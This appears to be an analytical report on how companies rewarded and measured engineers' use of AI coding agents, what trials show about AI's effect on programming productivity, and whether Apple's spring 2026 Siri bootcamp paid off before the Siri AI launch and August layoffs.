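In June, Meta sent another memo to about 6,000 employees. It described an "exponential increase" in use and said that individuals and teams had been unable to see or control what they consumed. The company planned a central dashboard, automatic alerts for unusual spending and, from 2027, token budgets. It also wanted engineers to rely more on its own assistant, MetaCode, and less on outside tools such as Claude.

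Uber and Meta both encouraged employees to use AI first and only later gave them good information about what it cost. If engineers had seen a live cost counter from the start, they might have learned to keep costs down while learning to use agents.

### Why rewarding tokens buys tokens

A hard and valuable job often uses a lot of tokens, but so does a simple job done badly.

In the calendar repair example, an agent given a clear request finishes in 30 steps and uses about 1.5 million tokens. If another engineer types only "fix the calendar bug", the agent might search the wrong folders and take 60 steps to make the same repair. Each step sends all the earlier text again, so the total would rise to about 4.8 million tokens. The second engineer would earn more than three times as many points in the ranking for doing the job worse. Good habits that a course might teach, such as giving precise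 instructions and starting a new session for each task, would lower an engineer's rank.

Engineers at other companies also inflated their AI use. One at Microsoft told Orosz they asked an agent questions that the documentation already answered, and had it build prototypes just to throw them away. The engineer was fairly new and feared that managers would notice low use. Salesforce showed its staff a minimum expected spend of $170 a month across two tools, and let them look up what their colleagues had spent. Many checked the average and aimed slightly above it. When enough people do that, the average keeps rising even if nobody's work changes.

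Orosz compares tokens with lines of code, which some managers once used to judge programmers. A programmer judged by line count has a reason to write ten lines where two would do. An agent makes the problem worse because it can keep using tokens overnight.

Amazon closed its own AI ranking in May after employees ran unnecessary tasks to improve their scores, according to a Financial Times report cited in Bu Shuqing's *亚马逊之后，Meta也限制AI使用量了*. It instead began using deployments, the releases of code into working systems, to judge whether engineers regularly used AI to produce something useful. Deployments are closer to what the company wants, because code has to pass some checks before release. But engineers can split one release into several, so a manager still needs to look at the work.

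### The case for heavy early use

Orosz criticised the rankings in April, but a month earlier he had defended them to the New York Times as "a supercheap way to learn about new and interesting ways of working". He said managers' older measures of programmers had faults too. His two positions are compatible if a company uses a ranking to find people worth learning from without rewarding them for their place on it.

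Shopify, which makes software for online shops, came close to this. It built a token ranking in 2025, and its head of engineering, Farhan Thawar, asked the heaviest users what they were making. He told Orosz that it was more interesting to see whose tokens cost the most than who had spent the most overall, because those engineers were doing in-depth work. The company later renamed the ranking a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition. It also cuts off anyone whose spending suddenly jumps until they confirm it was intentional, which has caught runaway agents. But Shopify counted AI use in performance reviews, so its engineers still had some reason to inflate their figures.

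There is a good argument for letting beginners waste tokens. People learn which tasks suit an agent partly by trying tasks that don't, and an engineer who worries about every dollar will try fewer of them. At the October prices used earlier, a hundred failed attempts at something like the calendar repair would cost about $97, much less than a day of an engineer's pay. This justifies a generous allowance, but it doesn't justify rewarding engineers for using it up, because they may then use tokens just to look busy, as the Microsoft engineer who threw away prototypes did.

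It is unclear how much Uber's engineers learned from months of heavy use. The cost of a session fell 52% from its June peak, but Medisetty mostly credits changes to the software, though better habits among the engineers may have contributed. The lower cost also doesn't show that the resulting code was better.

Uber and Meta may also be unusual. Huang and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis talked with more than 50 customers of AI companies. They blamed the two companies' troubles on poor incentives and lax oversight, which they did not find elsewhere. At many of the other organisations, most employees stayed far below their usage limits. The sample was not representative, because SemiAnalysis found some of its contacts at an industry conference. The firm also sells forecasts of AI spending to investors.

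### What a course adds

Uber and Meta mainly gave their engineers access to AI tools and a reason to use them. The engineers largely had to find time to learn while doing their ordinary work. A course is expensive because it sets that time aside. The median Uber software engineer in the United States earns $330,000 a year, according to pay figures Willison cites. At that rate, three weeks' pay for 200 engineers is about $3.8 million, slightly more than a year of Claude Code for all of them at Uber's spending limit.

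For that money, a company can reach engineers whom rankings tend to miss. Keen engineers with a large allowance will experiment anyway, but reluctant ones can meet a usage target by asking an agent pointless questions. In a course, a teacher can review and correct the work of both. The course also gives engineers time for work that takes a while to become useful, such as writing the tests an agent needs, without falling behind on their next feature.

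Counting only how many people finish a course can go wrong in much the same way as a ranking. Uber has a better approach for the agents it runs automatically, tracking what each accepted code change costs and how often engineers later have to undo one. Apple could judge its bootcamp similarly by comparing trainees' code changes from before and after the course, but it has published no such figures.

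## What experiments show about AI tools, training and productivity

Without output figures from Apple, any estimate of whether the bootcamp raised productivity must rely on studies of other programmers. Most of these studies measure the effect of AI tools, and very few vary the teaching. The most reliable are randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets an AI tool or which tasks they may use it for.

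### Code completion at three companies

The largest trials took place in 2022 and 2023, before Claude Code and Codex existed. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combines three experiments with GitHub Copilot, which then only completed code as programmers typed. Microsoft offered it to about half of 1,746 developers in September 2022. Accenture, a consulting firm, offered it to 61% of 320 developers in July 2023. An unnamed electronics manufacturer invited 3,054 developers to use it, in random order, over about six weeks in autumn 2023.

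Developers who took up Copilot completed 26% more pull requests a week. The standard error was 10.3 percentage points, so the true increase could plausibly be from 6% to 46%. The estimates were 27% at Microsoft, 18% at Accenture and 54% at the manufacturer, but only Microsoft's was clearly different from zero. Accenture abandoned a second experiment after layoffs affected 42% of the participants. Including that experiment lowers the overall estimate to 21%.

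These gains are well below the 55% speedup most often cited for Copilot. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, traces that figure to a short exercise in which 95 developers built a simple web server. Smaller gains are unsurprising in everyday work, which involves old code and other people's decisions.

### Slower with AI, and unaware of it

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, ran between February and June 2025. The 16 developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, and a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI for each one. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers described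 each task before the coin toss, so they could not look more productive by splitting their work into smaller pieces, as they could have if the trial had counted pull requests.

Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of almost 40%. Earlier trials had given them some reason to expect savings. Becker and colleagues cite *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), which found a 21% speedup when 96 Google engineers did one task typical of work at a large company.

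The gap between belief and measurement is a problem for any company that judges a course by asking trainees whether they work faster. METR's researchers taught the developers the basics of Cursor and checked that they could use it to edit their own code. Since everyone got this short lesson, the trial can't show whether it helped, but it was not enough to make these developers faster.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, when agents such as Claude Code were spreading. In it, 57 developers, ten of them from the first study, worked on more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group's speed.

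METR (2026) considers these figures unreliable, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Another completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made refusals more common. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task took.

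The missing tasks were probably the ones where AI saves the most time, so METR thinks the real speedup was larger than it measured. It is considering shorter trials with higher pay, trials in which everyone gets the same task, and trials that assign each developer, rather than each task, to work with or without AI. All three changes have drawbacks. For example, giving everyone the same task is less like real work, and developers who refuse to do half their tasks without AI are even less likely to agree to do all of them without it.

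Surveys avoid these problems, but they rely on people's estimates of their own productivity, which can be wrong. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, technical workers typically said that AI made them three times as fast and their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew how wrong the developers in the first trial had been.

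### Company records on coding agents

Because trials have become harder to run, the best recent evidence on agents comes from companies' own records. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) studied Microsoft's rollout of Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI. They used data on colleagues who never used either agent to predict how many pull requests active engineers who used one in the week of 5 January 2026 would have merged into Microsoft's code without it. Over the next 16 weeks, those engineers merged 24% more than predicted, with an interval from 14.5% to 33.7%.

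The engineers chose to use the agents, and people may start using one just as a busy stretch of coding begins. The researchers repeated the calculation with a false start date in October 2025 and found a change of about −1%, which could easily be chance. That makes a lasting difference between the two groups less likely, but it doesn't rule out the effect of something else that happened in January. The comparison group already had Copilot's completion and chat features, so the 24% is what agents added to older AI tools. Many Siri engineers may also have had such tools, since Xcode already offered completion.

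Engineers who used Copilot CLI gained 25% in the weeks when they used it, compared with 11% for those who used Claude Code. The researchers work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub, and they have no explanation for the difference. Different people used the two agents, so the comparison is poor evidence of which is better.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told them to double their merged pull requests within a year. They had unlimited use of Cursor and later Claude Code. By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2.

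Only part of that rise can be confidently attributed to AI. He and colleagues compared each developer's output with their own earlier output and with that of coworkers whose use of AI hadn't changed in the same month. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and was about 46% higher at the level of use reached by April 2026. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at once, so it could be due to better models, automated code review or something unrelated to AI. Two stricter methods put the average effect of adoption at only 14% and 18%, and neither estimate is statistically significant by the usual standard.

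The heaviest users roughly tripled their output within nine months, while light users gained nothing. If heavy use causes the gain, a course that has people work with an agent all day could produce it months sooner. But productive programmers may have more work to give an agent, and He and colleagues caution that they can't separate the two explanations with their data.

### More code and better software

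At the same company, the total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. AI reviewers covered 84% of pull requests by the end, up from 19%.

The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so the developers weren't just splitting the same work into smaller pieces. They also didn't undo a larger share of their changes than before. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though a count of undone changes doesn't capture faults that develop slowly or code that becomes hard to maintain.

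Other evidence on quality is mixed. In the Copilot trials, reviewers at Microsoft approved slightly more of the code after developers started using the tool, but at Accenture the share of builds that succeeded fell by 17%. *Echoes of AI* (2025) describes a randomised trial that found no added difficulty for later developers changing code written with AI, according to He and colleagues. *Vibe Coding* cites the 2024 DORA report, a large survey of software teams, in which individuals expected AI to make them more productive, yet their organisations were delivering software more slowly and less reliably.

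Researchers also disagree on how to measure productivity. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) found 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes in the studies they reviewed, and a typical study used five of them. They conclude that AI assistants can help, but that the evidence does not support a single answer for all settings.

Writing code is only one step in improving an assistant like Siri. Suppose an improvement takes ten weeks, four for coding and six for design, review and evaluation. If agents make the coding 26% faster, it takes 3.2 weeks, and the whole improvement takes 9.2 weeks. The team then finishes only 9% more improvements a year. The gain could be larger if agents also sped up the other six weeks, or smaller if the added code overloaded the evaluators.

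### What programmers understand of the code

Several experiments suggest that using an agent weakens the understanding a programmer needs to review its work. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a web game similar to tic-tac-toe. They randomly assigned each student either an agent that edited the code directly or a chatbot that offered only short, general examples. The students then answered questions about their own code without seeing it in full, and extended the game without the agent.

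Students with the agent built a more accurate game in less time but scored much lower on the questions. They extended the game slightly better than the others, but only because they started from better code. Among students whose first versions were equally good, those who had used the agent did worse at extending them. Students who pasted the task into the prompt and accepted every edit automatically tended to understand the least.

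Professionals may have the same problem. *Training for sustainable scientific software in the AI era* (2026) reports an experiment by Martin-Lopez and colleagues in which 69 students, researchers and professional developers worked both with and without AI. With AI, the median participant completed more than twice as much of the task, but correct answers to technical questions about the code fell from 100% to 87.5%. According to Balepur and colleagues, Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), a randomised trial from Anthropic, found that AI help also harmed the learning of new skills.

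The harm seems to depend on how people use the tool. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that in controlled experiments AI often improves people's immediate work but leaves their later unaided ability unchanged or lower, and that results vary a lot with how the interaction is designed. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming contests, from 2018 to 2025. Users who showed signs of letting AI replace their practice tended to improve more slowly, except those who had qualified for elite contests. These are correlations, and strong programmers may have used AI differently from the start.

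Siri's engineers already knew much of their code, so AI tools posed less risk to their understanding than to that of a student starting from scratch. The risk is greater for the new parts of Siri AI, which agents may have written and nobody has yet had to repair. A good course could reduce this risk by making trainees explain each change before accepting it.

### Having a tool and being taught to use it

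To find out whether a course is worth it, a company has to compare trained engineers with untrained ones who have the same tool. Suppose an engineer completes 10 changes a month without a coding agent, 12 with one, and 13 with one after a course. The agent raises output by 20%, and the course raises it about 8% above that level. A manager who compared 13 with 10 would credit the course with the whole 30% increase, though Apple could have achieved most of it by providing Claude Code licences without the course.

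Most of the studies above can't separate the effect of the tool from the effect of training. At Accenture, the developers who received Copilot could also attend an online session on how to install and use it, and managers encouraged them to try it. The comparison group got neither the tool nor the session. Use rose quickly at first but levelled off at just over 60%, much as at the other two companies, so the session doesn't seem to have persuaded reluctant developers. *Echoes of AI* describes another experiment in which participants had two weeks of Copilot training, after which those using it finished tasks 42% faster. This result also measures the effect of the tool, but among people trained to use it.

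Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, writes that gains in small studies may not appear in the wider economy partly because participants often receive training, while ordinary workers must find out for themselves how to use AI well. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026) offers some support for this. In its experiment, 179 students taught themselves about language models with either ChatGPT or other resources. How much ChatGPT helped depended on a student's skill at questioning it and checking its answers, not on grades or prior knowledge. Anand and Idan recommend short training in that skill, but their experiment did not test such training.

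In *Teaching Prompt-Based Programming with LLMs*, Tran, Marwan and Price (2026) tested a short lesson for beginners. They randomly assigned class sessions, with 55 engineering students in all, to a 45-minute lesson on either writing prompts or reading code. Before and after the lesson, students prompted a language model to solve eight small programming problems. Scores rose by 10.8 percentage points after the prompting lesson and by 1.1 after the code-reading lesson. The difference is less than one problem out of eight, and chance could explain it. The prompting lesson did significantly raise students' confidence, but that may not be entirely good, since developers in METR's first trial overestimated how much AI helped them.

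*Prompt Coach* (2026) tested an AI tutor that teaches people to write better prompts. Among 15 professional developers who already used AI assistants in their daily work, the average prompt quality score rose from 63.0 to 71.7, which suggests that experienced users still have something to learn. But the scores come from the same people before and after the tutoring, so practice alone may explain some of the rise, and better prompts don't necessarily lead to more finished work.

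The clearest gain from teaching comes from a business experiment, *Mapping AI into Production*, in which researchers randomly chose some of 515 fast-growing start-ups to learn how other firms had reorganised their work around AI. These start-ups found 44% more uses for AI, completed 12% more tasks and earned 1.9 times the revenue of the rest. According to thinkingaides, in *The Mapping Problem*, both groups could use the same AI tools and attend weekly three-hour technical sessions, so the difference came from learning where to apply AI. However, founders can change what their whole company does, while a Siri engineer mostly works on tasks somebody else has chosen.

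Engineers may learn as well from colleagues as from a course. At Microsoft, an engineer's odds of trying Copilot CLI in a given week were about three times as high if more than a quarter of the people under the same senior manager had recently used it. Similar people tend to work together, so colleagues' influence doesn't explain all of this difference. If it explains much of it, training most of a team at once has an advantage over training a few engineers at a time.

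None of these studies compared professional programmers who took a course of several weeks with others who kept working with the same agent. So the gain from a bootcamp like Apple's is unknown, and the effects of the tools are only a rough guide to it.

### How closely Siri matches the programmers studied

Siri's code is old, private and probably very large, and many of its engineers must know it well. The developers in METR's first trial worked on projects they knew well, which averaged 1.1 million lines, so in that respect the trial is closer to Siri's situation than the Copilot trials are. But the AI models used in it are now far out of date.

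The company that He and colleagues studied is a better match. Its central code dates from 2012, a year after Siri's launch, and by 2026 the company had about 6.5 million lines of code, all private. Adopting AI raised developers' output by 44% in codebases created since 2022. In older codebases the gain was 12%, which is too small to tell apart from zero. The newer code also used more modern technology, so age may not fully explain the difference. Siri's engineers worked on both old and new code, because the rebuilt assistant contains a lot of new code but still has to run features that Apple wrote years ago.

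One result from METR's second trial doesn't fit this pattern. The new recruits included people with smaller and younger projects, yet they gained less than the returning developers. Many tasks are missing from that trial, so the difference may mean little.

AI tools could also be less useful for Siri because its code is private. Language models were probably trained on a lot of open-source code but are unlikely to have been trained on Siri's, so an agent depends more on the files and instructions it reads during the task. Seniority matters less than the Copilot trial at Microsoft suggests. Less experienced developers gained more in that trial, but a study by He and colleagues found no significant difference between junior and senior engineers using newer tools.

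### When a three-week course pays for itself

An engineer who spends *w* weeks on a course and does no other work loses *w* weeks of output. If the course then raises their output by a fraction *g*, they gain *g* weeks of output in every week that follows. After *t* weeks they have gained *gt*, and they break even when *gt* = *w*:

*t* = *w*/*g*

Engineers who take a three-week course that raises their output by 20% need 3/0.2 = 15 weeks afterwards to make up the lost work. If the course had started on 15 April, it would have ended on 6 May, and they would have made up the lost work by 19 August, ten weeks after Apple previewed Siri AI and almost four weeks before the public release.

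The table applies the formula to the effects the studies found. METR measured time, so its results need converting to output. A developer whose tasks take 18% less time can do 1/0.82 = 1.22 times as much work, and one whose tasks take 19% longer does 16% less.

| Study | Change in output | Weeks to break even | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, at April 2026 levels of use | +46% | 6.5 | late June 2026 |
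| Cui and colleagues | +26% | 11.5 | late July 2026 |
| Murphy-Hill and colleagues | +24% | 12.5 | early August 2026 |
| METR, returning developers | +22% | 13.7 | 10 August 2026 |
| He and colleagues, on first use | +12% | 25 | late October 2026 |
| METR, new developers | +4% | 72 | September 2027 |
| Becker and colleagues | −16% | never | never |

The course would have had to raise output by 64%, starting the day it ended, to break even before the June preview. No study here found an average effect that large so soon after people started using a tool. Breaking even by the September release required only a 16% increase, which is achievable if the course got engineers who didn't use agents to start using them.

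If the trainees already used agents, only the extra gain from the teaching should be credited to the course. If that gain were 8%, as in the earlier example, they would need 36 weeks, until mid-January 2027, to make up for the work lost during the course. If they spent half of the course on useful work for Siri, both the lost work and the time needed to make up for it would be halved.

If the course had not made the trainees more productive, they would never have recovered the time they spent on it, and if it had made them less productive, they would have kept losing time. If they had become 16% less productive, as METR's first result implies, each would have lost three weeks to the course and another three by the September release. They could have gone back to their old methods if they had noticed the slowdown, but the developers in METR's study did not notice theirs.

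The formula also assumes that the gain lasts. At Microsoft, it showed no clear sign of fading over 16 weeks, slightly longer than the 15 in the example. But Murphy-Hill and colleagues report that an earlier study by He and colleagues, of Cursor in open-source projects, found that the gain had vanished by the third month. A 20% gain that lasts two months recovers only 1.7 of the three weeks.

Engineers who miss the course may also learn on their own. If the trainees start 20% ahead and the others catch up at a steady pace over *T* weeks, the average lead is 10% and the total gain is 0.1*T* weeks of output. The course then breaks even only if catching up takes at least 30 weeks. If it takes a year, the course breaks even after about 18 weeks instead of 15. Uber's engineers adopted Claude Code within months without such a course, though starting to use an agent is easier than learning to use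 it well.

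## What became of Siri and its team after April 2026

Apple presented Siri AI on 8 June 2026, 54 days after the news of the bootcamp, and released it to the public on 14 September. Between those dates it cut about 100 jobs in Siri and related software groups. There is little evidence that the bootcamp worked, or that Apple dismissed people it had trained.

### Siri AI as Apple presented it

*Apple debuts Siri AI at WWDC* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Mike Rockwell, who had run Siri since March 2025, introduced the new assistant, Siri AI. It went beyond the three abilities Apple had promised in 2024. Apple said people could ask it about almost any topic and ask follow-up questions. A separate Siri app keeps past conversations and syncs them across the user's devices. Siri AI can also answer questions about what the iPhone's camera shows, and it can draft and edit text almost anywhere the user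 types.

If a user asks for a hotel confirmation number from an old email, a component Apple calls the system orchestrator can find the email through the Spotlight index, a searchable record of what is on the device. It can also use the App Toolbox, which presumably holds the actions that apps offer. Both work entirely on the device. A language model then writes the answer, either on the device or on Apple's servers. It seems to run mostly on the servers, at least on the Mac. Andrew Cunningham of Ars Technica found that most Siri requests failed without an internet connection, as quoted in *Siri AI Ships (But Still Beta)* (Tsai, 2026).

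Apple's announcement doesn't mention Google. Engadget's *iOS 27 with Siri AI will be available on September 14* (2026) reports that Apple used Gemini models to train the models behind Siri AI. A common way to do this is to have a stronger model write answers that another model learns to imitate. If Apple did this, users would be talking to Apple's own models, though some of the quality of the answers would come from Google's.

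### The 2024 promise, item by item

The version Apple released on 14 September had all three abilities promised in 2024, according to iClarified's *Apple Launches Siri AI Beta With Personal Context* (2026). Apple illustrated them with new examples in its June and September announcements.

| Ability | Apple's example in 2024 | Apple's example in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Personal context | "When is Mom's flight landing?" | Find a hotel confirmation number in an old email |
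| Onscreen awareness | Add a friend's new address to his contact card | Add a team's home games to the calendar from its website |
| Actions in and across apps | Find the photos from Saturday's barbecue and send them to a friend | Edit and share a set of photos |

The new examples for the second and third abilities are about as hard as the old ones, but the hotel request is easier than the flight question because the confirmation number is in the email and doesn't change. A flight can be late, so Siri AI has to find the right booking and then look up the flight's current status. It may well manage both steps, since it can get current information from the web. But Apple did not repeat the flight question, which was central to the dispute over the 2024 demonstration, in its written announcement in June.

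Apple was also more careful about saying which features were already available. In 2024 it had described the same app actions in both the present and the future tense. In its September announcement, quoted by Tsai, it distinguished what users could already do, such as texting a friend in WhatsApp, from what they could do "soon", such as drafting an email in Microsoft Outlook.

MacRumors' *Some Apple Employees Have 'Concerns' About iOS 26.4's Revamped Siri* (2025) notes that the features were expected in iOS 18.4, in the spring of 2025, so they arrived about a year and a half late. People who bought an iPhone 16 in 2024 for these features can use them on that phone, but they don't get the more expressive voices or the improved dictation, which need an iPhone Air or an iPhone 17 Pro.

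### Release by language, device and region

The public could try test versions from July, according to MacTrast's *Apple Announces Date for Public Release of Upcoming Software Updates* (2026). Gizmodo reported that the September release would work only in English.

On 26 October Apple added French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish to Siri AI. It promised traditional Chinese, Norwegian, Turkish and Vietnamese by the end of the year, according to a statement quoted in Tsai (2026), *Siri AI Adds Languages*. That would bring the total to ten of the 16 languages Apple Intelligence supports. German is still missing, as Nicolas (2026) pointed out in *Siri AI*, and so are Danish, Dutch, Italian, Swedish and simplified Chinese. All six are spoken mainly where Apple can't yet offer Siri AI on the iPhone, which may be why it has put them last.

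Apple still called Siri AI a beta in late October, according to EconoTimes' *Apple Adds Five Languages to Siri AI Beta Through 27.2 Updates* (2026). The label means users can expect mistakes, but by then anyone with a supported device, language and location could use the assistant.

Siri AI reached older Apple TV boxes on 13 November, according to MacRumors' *Apple Guts Vision Pro Gaming and Immersive Video Teams, Trims Siri Staff* (2026). On the same day, Apple began selling HomeView, a device for entertainment and managing the home. This is probably the smart home display that Apple had held back until Siri improved.

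Apple also began testing limits on use. A November test version of iOS 27.3 gives each device a free daily allowance for Siri AI and other features that run on Apple's servers, with paid upgrades for more use. Apple had announced the principle earlier. 9to5Mac reported in September that most plans for iCloud+, Apple's paid storage service, would include a larger allowance.

iPhone and iPad users in the European Union have no access at all. In Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), the company blames the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that requires the largest technology platforms to open up to competitors. Apple says regulators would make it give any rival assistant direct access to users' private data and control over their apps as soon as Siri AI launched there. It proposed an intermediary program, the Trusted System Agent, through which rivals could use the same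 features safely, and wanted 18 months to introduce it. According to Apple, the European Commission rejected this and every other proposal. Apple is a party to the dispute, so its description of what the regulators demanded needs some caution.

On 8 June Apple contradicted itself about whether Europeans could use Siri AI on the Apple Watch. The main announcement said they could, but the statement about the EU said they could not, because the watch depends on a paired iPhone. The October statement confirmed that they could not. Europeans can use Siri AI on a Mac or a Vision Pro, if they set it to a supported language. In China Apple offers neither Siri AI nor the other new Apple Intelligence features while it works through regulatory requirements.

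These gaps have little to do with how well Siri's engineers program, because a faster team still could not settle a dispute with regulators.

### What reviewers found

In July, after a month with the test versions, Federico Viticci of MacStories called Siri AI "a much better Siri" that would probably be a massive success (Viticci, 2026, *Siri AI and Apple’s Trickle-Up Strategy*). His September review, quoted by Tsai, was more mixed. Viticci found the underlying models "subpar compared to the competition" for anything beyond simple questions, and wanted an agent mode for longer tasks. But he also found that Siri AI could do things in and with apps that no other company's agent could, and wrote that "by and large, what Apple has built works".

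Other reviewers were warmer. Ivan Mehta of TechCrunch had barely used Siri for years except to set timers and alarms, but now used it repeatedly for complex requests. David Pogue, a technology writer, called the new Siri "a life changer". Cunningham thought it so similar to Microsoft's Copilot and Google's AI answers that it was barely worth remarking on. This was partly a compliment, because Apple had finally released something usable.

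Pogue also ran the finished version through 125 tests, a better gauge of reliability than a general impression. The first version had failed because it was unreliable. With only 125 requests, though, an assistant that is right 80% of the time would usually score anywhere from 73% to 87%, and a different reviewer would choose different requests. Robby Walker's success rates for the first version came from inside Apple, on requests that nobody outside has seen, so a reviewer's score can't show exactly how much Siri improved.

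Some complaints were about how much of the device's resources the new features used. Howard Oakley, who writes about Macs, estimated that the AI features took up around 30 GB of storage on a typical Mac, but possibly as little as 10 GB. Users who dislike Siri AI can turn it off and return to the older assistant, which Apple now calls "Siri Classic".

Overall, reviewers found that the product works and is useful but does not lead its field. That is much better than the most popular comments on the April news had predicted.

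### The August job cuts

AppleInsider first reported that Apple had laid off about 60 people working on the Vision Pro headset. A day later, on 21 August, AppleInsider's *Apple's latest layoffs extend past just Vision Pro development teams* (2026) added that the Siri team had lost people too. According to MacRumors, Bloomberg counted approximately 100 layoffs in the Vision Products Group and 100 in the Siri and software groups. Dent (2026), in *Apple reportedly cut more than 200 jobs across Vision Pro and Siri*, put the total slightly higher.

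Apple confirmed the cuts, Elmer-DeWitt reported in *Apple confirms reports of layoffs in Siri and Vision Pro teams*. Apple said it was also creating new roles and that the people affected could apply for other jobs at the company. MacRumors reported that the new Siri roles were for the shift to Siri AI.

Oreskovic called the cuts tiny for a company with 166,000 employees, and 200 jobs are about 0.1% of that. But the cuts could be large for Siri. If Siri had 320 staff and all 100 people cut on the software side had worked on it, Siri would have lost 31% of its staff. The true share is probably lower, because the 100 include people from other software groups and Siri may have had more staff.

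In November, Mark Gurman reported that recent Siri layoffs had fallen on older infrastructure. Levytam (2026), in *Apple Reportedly Cuts Siri Jobs Tied to Older Infrastructure*, repeated that the layoffs had spared the newer AI systems behind the rebuilt assistant. Gurman was most likely adding a detail about the August cuts, not reporting a second round. His report matches what MacRumors wrote in August about new jobs for Siri AI, and there is no clear sign of another round in 2026. But "recent" is a little loose for cuts made three months earlier, so a second, smaller round remains possible.

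The cuts make sense for a team that has just replaced most of its product, but Apple still needs people who understand the old one. Siri Classic remains available to anyone who opts out of the beta, and iPhone users in the EU, German speakers and owners of phones too old for Siri AI still depend on the older assistant. If "older infrastructure" includes the software behind that assistant, Apple now has fewer people to maintain a system that many of its customers use every day.

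### Leadership after the launch

AppleInsider's *Siri AI chief may step down as more Apple departures are rumored* (2026) reported on 8 November that Rockwell was considering leaving at least the post of head of Siri AI. It did not report a decision. If Rockwell leaves the post, Siri will need its third leader in two years.

John Ternus became chief executive, and Tim Cook stayed on as executive chairman. Oreskovic thought Apple had timed the August cuts to get unpleasant work done before Ternus took over.

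Gurman also reported in November that staff saw little change in how Apple works, according to MacRumors. If they are right, the new managers and tools had not yet changed the organisation much. But this is the view of some unnamed employees about the whole company, so it is weak evidence about what 200 engineers learned in the spring.

### Whether the course took place

The reports from the summer do not confirm that the bootcamp took place. Apple's June announcement does not mention it, but a product press release would hardly cover staff training. Nolan's account of the presentation and the articles by MacRumors and Oreskovic on the job cuts do not mention it either. The omission from the articles on the job cuts is slightly more significant, because a reporter who knew that Apple had just trained the people it was dismissing would have had a good reason to say so.

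The Information's article remains the main evidence, and it describes a plan. Apple could have held the course as planned, shortened it, or moved it to the autumn. The plan was specific enough, and the course close enough to starting, that it probably took place in some form.

### Whether it helped Siri AI ship

The launch date is poor evidence that the course helped. Apple releases its software every September, and when a feature isn't ready it usually leaves the feature out or labels it a beta. Better evidence would be how much Apple finished and how well it worked.

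A simple calculation shows how little the timely launch should change anyone's mind. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the course helped and that it didn't. Suppose also that Siri AI had a 95% chance of shipping in September with that help, and an 85% chance without it. After the launch, the probability that the course helped is:

(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.85) ≈ 0.53

The launch raises the probability from 50% to 53%. A much larger increase would require believing that Siri AI was very unlikely to ship without the course. There was some reason to doubt that it would ship, since MacRumors reported in October 2025 that some Apple employees had concerns about the new Siri, and Apple then missed its target of March or April. But the design had been running inside Apple since at least June 2025, and the agreement with Google gave Siri better models in January. Both came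 before the bootcamp and are stronger explanations for a working product.

Better evidence would start with the course dates and a list of who took it. Apple could then compare the trainees' work with that of the core developers who stayed behind. Suppose the trainees merged an average of eight code changes a week in March and 11 in July, while the others went from nine to 11. The trainees gained three and the others two, so the course could account for at most about one extra change a week. Without the comparison, a manager might credit the course with all three, although everyone merges more small fixes in the months before a release.

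Even that comparison would be flawed, because Apple did not choose the two groups at random. It presumably kept back the people the project needed most, and their work may have changed in other ways over the summer. Apple would also have to check whether the extra changes made Siri AI better, for instance by counting the faults each group's code caused.

The reviews offer weak evidence that the course may have helped. Viticci praised what Siri AI can do inside apps, and coding agents could have sped up connecting app actions to Siri. The weaknesses he named, the models and the missing agent mode, depend more on research and product decisions than on coding speed. But Apple had been connecting app actions since 2024, and other teams write many of the apps, so most of this work could have happened without the trainees.

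Given its timing, the course is much more likely to have helped with the summer's repairs than with the June preview. A modest gain in output would have been enough to make up for the engineers' time on the course by September, but no published evidence shows that this happened.

### Whether Apple dismissed the people it trained

Supporting the second conclusion would require a list of names, or at least accounts from a few former employees who attended the course and then lost their jobs. Neither Apple nor any report on the cuts has provided such evidence.

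Some overlap between trainees and dismissed staff would be unsurprising even if Apple had ignored the course when it chose whom to dismiss. If 200 of 320 Siri staff were trainees and Apple had dismissed 100 of the 320 at random, about 62 of those dismissed would have been trainees. Finding 60 former trainees among those 100 would therefore be no evidence of a link. Evidence of a link would be that trainees lost their jobs at a clearly higher rate than staff who did not attend the course.

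A higher rate would still not prove that the course was a prelude to dismissal. In April, Apple could most easily spare people who were not building the new assistant, and many of them probably worked on the older Siri. The August cuts reportedly fell on older infrastructure. Working on the older Siri could therefore have made engineers more likely both to attend the course and to lose their jobs.

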